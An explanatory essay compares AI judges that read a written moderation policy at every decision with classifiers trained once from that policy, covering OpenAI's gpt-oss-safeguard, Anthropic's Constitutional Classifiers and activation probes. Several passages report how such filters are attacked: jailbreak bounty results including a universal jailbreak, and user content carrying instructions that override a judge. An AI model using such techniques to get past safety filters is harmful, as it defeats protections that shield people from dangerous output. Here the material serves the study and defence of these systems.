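# What is lost when a written policy is trained into a fixed classifier

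## How a written policy becomes an automatic filter

Social media platforms and AI companies rely on automatic filters to decide which posts, prompts and model answers to block. These filters are usually based on a policy written in natural language, which sets out what the organisation allows and forbids, with definitions, exceptions and reasons. The organisation can give this policy to a language model with every item the model has to judge. Or it can use the policy once to produce labelled examples, train a classifier on them, and then run the classifier without the policy. The question is what the organisation loses by choosing the classifier, and whether a model that is given the policy each time avoids that loss.

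### What a policy contains

Moderation policies run to thousands of words. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four of them and sorted the text by function. Label descriptions name the forbidden categories and define them briefly. The rationale gives the principles behind the rules. The details specify what each label covers and excludes.

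| Platform | Whole policy (words) | Details | Rationale | Label descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Most of the difference in length comes from the details. They make up about 40% of the Bluesky text and 81% of Meta's, which would take a person close to two hours to read. The Bluesky figure needs some care because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use. The researchers rebuilt them with a language model's help, mostly from the documentation of Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses.

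A clause is a single rule, exception or definition in a policy, and many clauses limit other clauses. In Majumdar and colleagues' version of Bluesky's policy, crude language counts as rude only when it attacks a person or group, so swearing at a situation or an object does not count. Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* similarly bans attempts to buy, sell or trade prescription drugs, but exempts legitimate online healthcare businesses that offer delivery, provided that only adults can see the post and that it tells readers to consult a health professional or obtain a valid prescription. The policy also allows anyone to debate the drugs' legality or medical merits, or to post news about them.

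The reason behind a rule can settle a case that the rule gets wrong. In April 2022, when Sri Lankan hospitals were running out of medicines, someone posted a request for donated drugs on the Facebook page of a Sri Lankan medical trade union. Meta's rules prohibited asking for drugs, but Meta left the post up because the rules' stated aim was to encourage safety and a strict reading worked against that aim. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, upheld this outcome in *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), but objected that Meta had not told users about such allowances. A filter given only the 2022 prohibitions, without the reason for them, would have had no basis for allowing the post. Meta's current rules include an explicit exception for donating prescription drugs during a crisis, which covers part of what previously had to be inferred from the rules' aim.

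### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a model that assigns content to categories. It typically scores how strongly an item resembles the forbidden class, often from 0 to 1, and the operator sets the threshold at which the filter acts. Bluesky sends images to Hive's classifier, which returns scores for 128 classes. Bluesky's own software then applies a self-harm label if the self-harm score is at least 0.96, and a porn label if the sexual activity score is at least 0.90. An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm gets no label from that rule, even though a person might consider it a clear case.

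A false positive is allowed content that the filter blocks, and a false negative is forbidden content that it lets through. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and raising it does the reverse.

Forbidden content is rare on most platforms, so even a low false positive rate can mean that a large share of the posts a filter blocks are allowed ones. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. Suppose a filter screens a million such posts, wrongly blocks 1% of the allowed ones and misses 10% of the forbidden ones. It blocks 24,300 forbidden posts and 9,730 allowed ones, so more than a quarter of the posts it blocks are allowed. When Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for misuse filters at Google DeepMind, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic (*Building Production-Ready Probes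 For Gemini*).

### Two inputs or one

A policy-reading judge is a model that takes an item of content x and the policy text P as input and returns a label J(x, P) for x under P. A fixed classifier takes only x as input and returns a label f(x). P affects the classifier only through its training labels.

An annotator A (a person or a model) applies the policy P to each training item x and produces a label y = A(x, P). Training then adjusts the filter f until f(x) matches y as closely as possible across the training set. After that, the organisation could delete P and the filter would work as before. If f handles an exception correctly, that is because the labels of some training examples depended on that exception, or because f happened to generalise correctly from examples whose labels did not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two policy-reading models, similarly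 describes traditional classifiers as inferring the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

With J, an operator can hold x constant, change P, and get a different label. This matters because the same action can receive different judgments under different policies, as Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGuard*. A fixed classifier gives only one answer per item. A judge can also return more than a label. For example, *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policy-reading models, requires them to identify every rule that an item violates.

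The prompted models that Kramár and colleagues tested as judges returned a decision without a score, so there was no threshold to adjust. An operator who finds such a filter too strict has to edit the policy text. Some judges do produce scores, and their operators can adjust either the threshold or the text.

### The routes from text to filter

There are several ways to build either kind of filter, and they differ in where the text is at the moment of decision.

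The simplest method is to paste the policy into the prompt of a general-purpose language model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gave the practice its name. Majumdar and colleagues built such a prompt from an instruction to act as a content moderator, the community guidelines, the labelling rules, the post itself and a format for the answer. The model replied with one category code and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The model has not been trained on the particular policy, but the prompt includes policy text for every decision. The amount of text varies. Majumdar and colleagues also ran versions with only the label descriptions, so a "prompted" model does not always have the policy's exceptions and reasons to work from.

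General models can be slow and costly for this work, so several groups have trained specialised models to apply whatever policy is supplied with the content. These include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models and the AdaGuard models of Feng and colleagues, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and judge records of what AI agents did. AdaGuard's training data includes altered versions of both policies and behaviour, and each example has an explanation and a complete list of the violated rules. The altered policies are presumably meant to stop the model from memorising a verdict for each action. *LPG* (2026) describes a variant that saves time by doing most of its reasoning in internal representations instead of written words. In all of these models, the policy text is again part of the input at every decision. The weights hold a general skill at applying policies, and the next policy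 a model is given may be one that was not in its training data.

A developer can also teach a general model the text itself and then leave it out of the prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out one such procedure:

1. The developers insert the relevant part of the safety specification into the prompt, and the model reasons about it and answers.
2. They strip the specification from the record and fine-tune the model on what remains, which teaches it to bring up the specification unprompted.
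3. In a round of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policies scores the answers.

Anthropic uses a related method with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic trains later versions on the results. After this training, the weights hold the text in some form. The model may write out passages from memory before it answers, but it applies a recollection, P*, that is not guaranteed to equal P. These models mostly answer users rather than label content, so they act as filters only in that they refuse some requests.

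"Constitution" also refers to a text used to train a separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote one that lists harmful classes of content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual training to refuse generated queries in these classes, with both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples to produce more, added ordinary harmless queries, and fine-tuned classifiers on the result. The classifier for model answers produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold.

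*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, was built in a similar way. Its developers fixed the constitution before generating any training data, and for each harmful behaviour they also listed legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support. When the examples are synthetic, P determines which items the classifier trains on as well as how they are labelled. A clause for which the developers generated no examples probably has little effect on the classifier.

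The classifier does not receive the constitution when it makes a decision, although it may still receive some instructions. Sharma and colleagues give their input classifier each conversation in a fixed template, with instructions to determine whether the conversation contains information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, or an attempt to teach the model a cipher. The template also includes general advice about caution and overzealousness, but omits the constitution's lists of harmful and harmless topics. Because the template is the same for every item, the classifier still computes a function f(x) of the item alone.

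The older practice is to have people label the data. Palla and colleagues describe the standard sequence, in which policy experts write guidelines, annotators label content under them, and a model trains on the labels. The classifier therefore learns from the annotators' verdicts and not from the text of the policy. Annotators often also use a second document that sets out how to apply the policy. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled posts for their benchmark, two annotators first tried 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote a codebook of decision rules for edge cases. They still disagreed at first on 31 of the 1,000 random posts. Those labels were used to test models, but anyone who labels training data has to fill the same gaps in the policy. If a policy-reading judge labels the data instead of people, the process is a form of distillation, in which a smaller or faster model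 learns to reproduce the decisions of a slower one.

When a platform buys its classifier, the classifier is less closely tied to the platform's written policy. Bluesky, for example, uses scores from Hive, which defines the classes being scored. Bluesky connects those scores to its policy only by choosing which classes count towards each label, and at what threshold.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, rather than text. The simplest kind averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens to get a single vector h(x), then computes the score σ(w·h(x) + b), where w and b are learned parameters and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter acts. Kramár and colleagues trained several kinds of probe to detect requests for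 help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes of this sort in Gemini. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for Anthropic's filters on exchanges that were each labeled harmful or not. A probe has no access to the policy when it scores an exchange, and the only information about the policy in each training example was that label.

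### One forum policy, two posts

A small invented policy makes the difference easier to follow. Suppose a health forum adopts four clauses:

1. No offers to sell prescription medicines.
2. Members may post news and health education.
3. Licensed pharmacies are exempt.
4. In doubt, ask whether a reader could buy the medicine through the post.

One easy case is the post "Selling 28 amoxicillin capsules, unopened, £15, message me." A judge with the policy in its prompt classifies this as an offer to sell a prescription medicine under clause 1. The post is neither news nor education, nothing marks the member as a pharmacy, and there is no doubt for clause 4 to resolve, so the judge returns "block". A fixed classifier is trained on a few thousand posts labelled under the same policy, including many like this one, with a drug name, a price and an invitation to write. It might give the post a score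 of, say, 0.98 against a threshold of 0.90, so the filter blocks it too. On posts like this, the two designs differ mainly in running cost.

The next example is a doubtful case. It reads, "Semaglutide slows the stomach, which is why many people feel sick in the first weeks. If your chemist has run out, a pharmacist I know has pens for £90. Write to me."

Clause 2 covers the post's opening sentence. Clause 3 might seem to cover the rest, but it exempts licensed pharmacies, and a pharmacist who sells through an acquaintance is not obviously a licensed pharmacy. It is also unclear whether clause 1 applies, because the member is not personally selling anything. Under the test in clause 4, the right label is "block", because a reader could buy the medicine through this post. The judge may still misread clause 3 or stop at clause 2, because having P as an input guarantees only that the judge has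 the test available.

The fixed classifier returns a score that depends on its training set. If the annotators came across posts that mixed advice with a seller's contact, asked the question in clause 4 and labelled those posts forbidden, the classifier might give this post a score of 0.93, and the filter would block it. If the training set held only plain adverts and plain health advice, the post would resemble both, and the filter might let it through with a score of 0.6. In both cases, nobody asks the question in clause 4 about this post. The classifier extrapolates from the answers annotators gave about other posts, possibly months earlier.

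Clause 3 is difficult for both designs because the wording of a post rarely shows whether the seller holds a pharmacy licence. The forum would have to check the licence and include the result in x. Otherwise the judge has to guess, and the classifier learns at best what pharmacies' posts tend to sound like, which an unlicensed seller can copy.

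## The case for reading the policy at every decision

The main argument for giving a model the policy text at every decision is that labelled examples are a poor substitute for it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it noted that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and "never actually sees the safety policy".

The examples may not contain enough information to recover the policy, even if every label is correct. Two policies that assign the same label to every item in the training set will produce the same classifier, although they may disagree about other items. For example, if the training set contains no posts by pharmacies, the health forum's policy gives the same labels with or without its exemption for licensed pharmacies, so a classifier cannot learn the exemption from those labels. More data helps only if it includes cases on which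 the two policies disagree, and exceptions often concern rare cases. A judge that reads the policy has the exemption in its input from the start.

OpenAI recommends its models where a harm is new or changing and the policy has to adapt quickly, where the subject is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, where developers lack enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk, and where good, explainable labels matter more than speed. It gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. Operators like these probably know what they want to forbid long before they have thousands of labelled examples.

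### How OpenAI trained its models to apply a supplied policy

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of an approach that OpenAI first developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI started with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. In outline, each training case has a policy P, an item of content x and a human expert's correct verdict y. The model reasons in writing, returns a label J(x, P) and earns a reward when that label equals y. According to OpenAI, this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment.

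Safety Reasoner therefore also learned from expert labels. Unlike a fixed classifier, it had P in its input, but it would learn to use the text only if the training policies differed enough to change the right answers. If every training example used the same policy, a model could earn the same reward while ignoring the text. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its technical report gives the number of policies or how much they varied.

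The open models come in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone may download and modify them. They can classify a user's message, a model's answer or a whole chat. They return a label and the reasoning they wrote before it (their chain of thought). The operator decides how to use both, and can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

The model's reasoning is one of the main attractions, because a developer can look at a wrong verdict, see which clause the model misread, and reword it. But the reasoning is not a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the company put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought, and warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

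### OpenAI's scores and later results

OpenAI ran three tests of how well the models classify content. In the first, an internal test, it gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under all of them. The second used a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from users' queries to an open-source chatbot. For these two, OpenAI reported F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden items that the model flags.

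| Model | Exact match on all policies | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Exact match is a strict measure because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong, so a model that scores 46.3% is more accurate than that on each policy. If a model is right with probability p under each of k policies, and its errors are independent, it gets everything right with probability p^k. A score of 46.3% would then mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. OpenAI did not publish k. The errors are probably not independent, since a confusing post is likely to cause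 errors under several policies at once, and accuracy per policy would then be lower than these figures.

Training on policy labelling raised exact match by 13.8 points for the larger safeguard model and 11.5 for the smaller one, compared with the gpt-oss models they came from. Both scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model. So developers can train a model to apply a supplied policy, and general ability is only part of that skill. The gains on the public datasets were smaller, between 2.5 and 4.2 points, and gpt-5-thinking stayed ahead on ToxicChat. There OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its own policies, so some of the errors may reflect a mismatch between that prompt and the standard used to label the data.

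All six models in the table take the policy as input. None is a traditional classifier, so these scores can't show whether reading the policy works better than training on it.

Other groups have since tested the same models on harder policies, with worse results. On *SafePyramid*, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 38.6% of cases when each rule stood alone, but in only 2.0% when the policies included exceptions and conditions. GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 54.0% and 35.3%. When the researchers instead asked the 120b model about one rule at a time, with the relevant context, its score on the policies with exceptions rose to 42.3%. It seems to handle most individual rules but make mistakes when it has to combine about thirty of them. Deciding whether to block something is easier than naming every violated rule, but an operator who wants to know why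 it was blocked needs the rules as well.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added new policies for the existing models. OpenAI lists gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview that operators run on infrastructure they control, and does not serve it through its API.

### The policy as the prompt

In February 2025, Palla and colleagues at Spotify made a broader case for this design and listed their concerns about it. They point out that relabelling old data is often impractical when a platform revises its guidelines, so a classifier may train on verdicts from several versions of a policy. If the policy is the prompt, the organisation edits the text and has no old labels to reconcile.

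The same directness makes the wording matter more. Individual annotators' mistakes tend to average out in a large set of labels, but a badly phrased clause in a prompt affects every decision that depends on it. Palla and colleagues tested this with requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists, taken from a dataset of 2,115 that moderators had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, the same policy in several styles. A version with bullet points and sections did best and a wordy version did worst. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. An operator who compared only the averages would miss these differences.

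In a further test, the researchers added facts and examples to the policy step by step, and average accuracy rose, though unevenly across categories. So the problem with the wordy version was probably its padding rather than its length. The experiment used one small model from 2024 and one kind of content, and newer models may be less sensitive to format. Operators still have good reason to test several phrasings of a policy before adopting one.

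Palla and colleagues also worry that, because language models handle structured rules well, policy writers may be tempted to prefer rules that a model can process over rules that fit the problem. Questions that depend on context could turn into yes-or-no tests, and platforms could converge on similar, easily enforced policies. They compare this to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made local stations' programming more alike. Human annotators used to counteract this by bringing their knowledge of social context to the training data, and prompting a model removes that step. The objection is fair when the alternative is a classifier trained on people's labels, but much weaker when the alternative is a classifier trained on synthetic examples, like Anthropic's, because annotators have little part in that process either.

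Palla and colleagues worry about who ends up making policy when the policy is a prompt. An engineer with no training in policy may rephrase a clause to raise accuracy and also change what it forbids, while the policy expert has to learn how models respond to wording. If a decision turns out badly, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the text, the model's interpretation of it, or both. They recommend that engineers and policy experts work together on prompts, test them on a library of difficult cases, and record every change and the reason for it.

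OpenAI's experience with teen safety suggests that drafting a policy is hard. When OpenAI published its teen policies in March 2026, it acknowledged that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can cause gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filtering that is too broad. It therefore wrote six policies as ready-made prompts, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic or violent roleplay, with advice from the children's media group Common Sense Media and the organisation everyone.ai. An organisation that chooses a policy-reading judge thus does less labelling but more drafting. The resulting policy is at least easy to share, and a developer can translate one of OpenAI's policies, or add an exception to it, without training anything.

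### How far the approach has spread

Several companies now build models that accept a policy at run time, but the companies differ in how much of the policy they put in the input. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 28 default risk categories. The prompt lists only the names of these categories, and the model learned the standards behind them in training. An operator can add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one, by describing the change in the prompt. The model therefore reads the standards only for these changes, and works much like a fixed classifier for the rest of the policy.

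To train this ability, Alibaba's researchers had a language model write new rules for existing examples, some preserving the original verdict and others reversing it. A second pass produced a new verdict from the rule and the content, and another model discarded examples that did not follow logically. On a test with newly added e-commerce rules, the resulting model had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which raised almost no false alarms but missed 36% of the violations. The general model Qwen3-8B scored 0.92 when it reasoned in writing first and 0.49 when it did not. Alibaba made both the benchmark and the specially trained model, so the ranking deserves some caution. But the large gap between the two Qwen results suggests that a model without special training relies heavily on written reasoning to apply an unfamiliar rule.

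In *SingGuard* (2026), Bai, He and colleagues at Ant Group extended the approach to images. Their model goes through the active rules one by one and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable. They trained it on the same content under different policies because they found that a model may not change its judgment when given a new policy in a prompt. Under changed rules, their model was right in 74.2% of cases, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

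Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to supervising AI agents. In their AdaGuard models, a rule's identifier has no meaning beyond the policy supplied with it, so "rule 3" can forbid different things under different policies. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 89.3% accuracy on their own benchmark and 71.8% on DynaBench, an outside benchmark.

### Cost, speed and accuracy

The obvious objection is the amount of compute required. OpenAI reported that in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else. An AI company may accept that, since it already runs a large model to generate each answer. A social media platform needs very little compute to store and display a post, so running a reasoning model on each post could take many times more. The 16% also understates the compute needed to read the policy at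 every decision, since in some domains OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as hard to scale across all of a platform's content.

Developers have considerably reduced a related problem, latency, which is the delay before a verdict. With full written reasoning, *SingGuard* takes 7.28 seconds per item, far too long to delay a chat message. Its fast mode answers directly in 0.43 seconds, but accuracy under changed rules falls from 74.2% to 72.0%. A hybrid mode first gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, then reasons through the rules only if the model's confidence does not exceed a threshold. It averages 0.67 seconds and reaches 73.8%, keeping most of the accuracy gain from reasoning in less than a tenth of the time. All three modes include the policy in the input.

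*YuFeng-XGuard* is fast because it gives the verdict as the first token and writes an explanation only on request. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have helped to produce it, so it may be less useful for finding out what went wrong. A faster 0.6-billion-parameter version, distilled from the larger model, was not trained on changing policies. An operator who picks it for speed may lose the ability to apply a changed policy, which was the reason for the design.

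*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports even shorter delays for checking agents' actions against editable policy trees. Checks took 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 for the full pipeline, with 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases. But the system pairs a direct classifier with a separate audit tree and permission gate, so the 58 milliseconds is not a measure of how long a language model takes to read and apply a policy. In trials with a working agent, the gate was faster than a language model acting as judge, but the agent completed fewer of its normal tasks.

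OpenAI also deals with latency by running Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases, so the user sees the content while the check is still running and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if necessary. This is reasonable for a rude joke, but much less so for harmful instructions that a user needs to see only once.

Reading text at every decision also makes the judge vulnerable to attack, because the content may contain instructions to it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put the operator's instructions above the user's, but in a test where a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the 120b model scored 0.728 for resistance and the 20b model scored 0.512. Both did worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. The test used a chat setting, and OpenAI considers the result less important because end users are not supposed to chat with these models. An operator still should not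 dismiss it, because users write much of the content that a filter has to judge. Feng and colleagues take the sensible precaution of putting the policy in the system instruction and marking the content as untrusted, but this does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

The most serious objection comes from OpenAI, which lists among gpt-oss-safeguard's limitations that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform it. OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks, yet it also recommends policy-reading models for highly nuanced domains. These recommendations can both be right if the choice depends on how much good training data is available. A small classifier does badly on a nuanced subject when it has few examples, but with a great many good ones it may outperform a model that has only the policy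 text. OpenAI gives no figures for the gap and does not say whether the classifiers did better on rare exceptions or only on the ordinary cases that dominate an average.

The number of human labels needed may also be falling. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates training data for a custom policy from a task description and a small set of unlabelled examples, and has several models debate whether each label is correct. Across the policies tested, small models fine-tuned on this data consistently outperformed both dedicated guardrail models and leading proprietary models, including reasoning models. If this result holds more widely, a shortage of labelled examples will no longer be a strong reason to prefer a policy-reading judge. The gaming forum could write its policy, generate the examples and train a classifier for cheating. It would then need the judge mainly for rules that change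 too often to retrain on, or for exceptions that the generated examples don't cover.

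## The case for training the policy into weights

A judge that reads the policy has to process all of it again for every item, although most items are clearly allowed. An organisation that trains a classifier pays for interpreting the policy only once, during training. After that, the running cost depends on the size of the classifier and the length of the content, so Meta's long policy would cost no more to enforce this way than Bluesky's short one.

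Speed matters most when a chatbot's answer appears on the screen as the model writes it. A classifier that scores every token can stop such an answer partway through, without waiting for a judge to write out its reasoning.

A classifier also gives the operator a stable boundary. As long as the weights and threshold stay the same, the same item gets the same score, so tests from before the launch still apply to the running filter. Palla and colleagues found that with a judge, a small change in the policy's wording can alter individual verdicts even when average accuracy barely changes.

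Classifiers may also be less vulnerable to instructions hidden in the content, which can mislead a language model acting as a judge. Classifier training rewards only the correct label, never following instructions in the text. The difference is one of degree, since many classifiers are themselves fine-tuned language models, and attackers can still try to disguise the content.

An organisation that trains its policy into a classifier can keep the written text. People can discuss and amend it, then rebuild the classifier from it, much as programmers edit source code and recompile it. Sharma and colleagues make this argument for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which can be extended to a new threat by adding a category to the constitution and generating new examples, with no manual data collection. (Anthropic revised its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.) However, engineers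 design compilers to preserve the meaning of source code, and training offers no such guarantee, so the organisation has to measure whether the classifier matches the text.

### From constitution to classifier

Sharma and colleagues built the best-documented version of their system to block help with chemical weapons, and printed its constitution. The forbidden categories range from acquiring restricted chemicals to delivering a weapon, and include getting around export controls. The allowed categories, headed "harmless", are in three lists: everyday chemistry, such as baking; harmless requests on other subjects, such as a workout plan; and harmful requests on other subjects, such as making counterfeit money. The third list is included because this classifier is only for chemical weapons, so it has to learn to let requests about other kinds of wrongdoing through.

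Adding synthetic examples generated from the allowed half of the policy improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, compared with using only a general pool of harmless data. These examples help catch attacks because the researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives under a limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

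A model wrote queries and answers for every class, and then another model removed any refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompt, and rewrote examples in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Outside contractors supplied the fixed set of ordinary harmless queries, so Anthropic did not need its customers' conversations for this.

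The researchers left out a further batch of machine-generated attacks because its "benign" examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier. They advise other developers to check that benign queries do not come close to the boundary. This is sensible if the labels near the boundary are unreliable, but a policy's exceptions often fall there, so leaving out those examples can also keep a classifier from learning a clause that rarely applies.

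The classifier for users' messages is a language model that completes a fixed sentence with a verdict. The classifier for answers is more complicated because it has to work on unfinished text. Suppose an answer consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T and has a single label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful. The researchers trained the classifier to predict y from every opening stretch of the answer, by minimising

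λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which the researchers kept, with weight λ, to guard against overfitting. During training they gradually replaced the prediction at each token with the highest prediction so far. This matches how the filter works in practice, since it can't take back a decision to stop. In tests on complete attacks, the filter cut the answer off too late in 1.17% of attempts.

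Classifiers also did best when the researchers fine-tuned them from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in how to behave. Models that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because they retained the idea of harm from that earlier training. Such a model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, even though the constitution covers only chemical weapons. Earlier training could also affect how a general assistant applies a policy from its prompt, although this experiment did not test that. If it does, a classifier trained on an unusual policy might follow it more closely than an assistant that can read it.

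Finally, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks while raising the false positive rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They set looser limits for two other datasets.

### What the first generation achieved

When Anthropic announced the method in February 2025, it reported a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%.

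The 4.4% comes from prompts that all aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered enough of the points in a rubric, which a language model had drawn up from an unguarded model's answers. The figure therefore measures how well the filter blocks answers to those ten questions, however people ask them. The test left out much of the constitution's forbidden half and all of its allowed half.

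The refusal figure is an average over traffic in which few people ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues also tested subjects closer to what the constitution forbids. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. They also blocked an additional 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions beyond those the model itself refused. The constitution does not forbid advanced chemistry, so wrongly flagging a quarter of the GPQA chemistry questions is a large error, and it is not visible in the overall average. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers attribute them mostly to the classifiers' limited ability and not to the method.

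The same caution applies to tests with human attackers. In the first, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployed. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for a week, with 339 participants and eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

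Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers, fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had only instructions, one reasoned in writing first, and one had 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. OpenAI also concedes that well-trained classifiers can outperform its policy-reading models. Together, these findings look like strong support for training.

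The experiment is weaker evidence for training the policy into weights than it appears, because the prompted models were given a short description of the task without the constitution's lists of allowed and forbidden subjects. It shows that fine-tuning beat a brief prompt with the models of that time. A fair test of the two designs would put the full constitution in the prompt and use a model trained to apply a supplied policy.

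### The 2026 system

The second generation came in January 2026 and focused mainly on reducing compute. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers for messages and answers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute. They then added a filter that uses less compute, so that the classifier had to examine only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the filter is a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the answer.

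The probe scores every exchange, and about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores as

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and refuses if the result is too high. A false alarm from the probe alone costs some compute but doesn't lead to a refusal, so the operator can afford a sensitive probe. The two also tend to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

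A probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the complete system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Designs that read a policy at every decision all need far more.

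| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Anthropic describes the final system as its most robust, and it has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the first-generation design, and the attempts were independent, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find between three and four serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of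 finding one or none. The evidence that the final system costs less to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the first generation, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 points of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a first-generation design with different thresholds and a broader constitution, and it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The drop from that baseline is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

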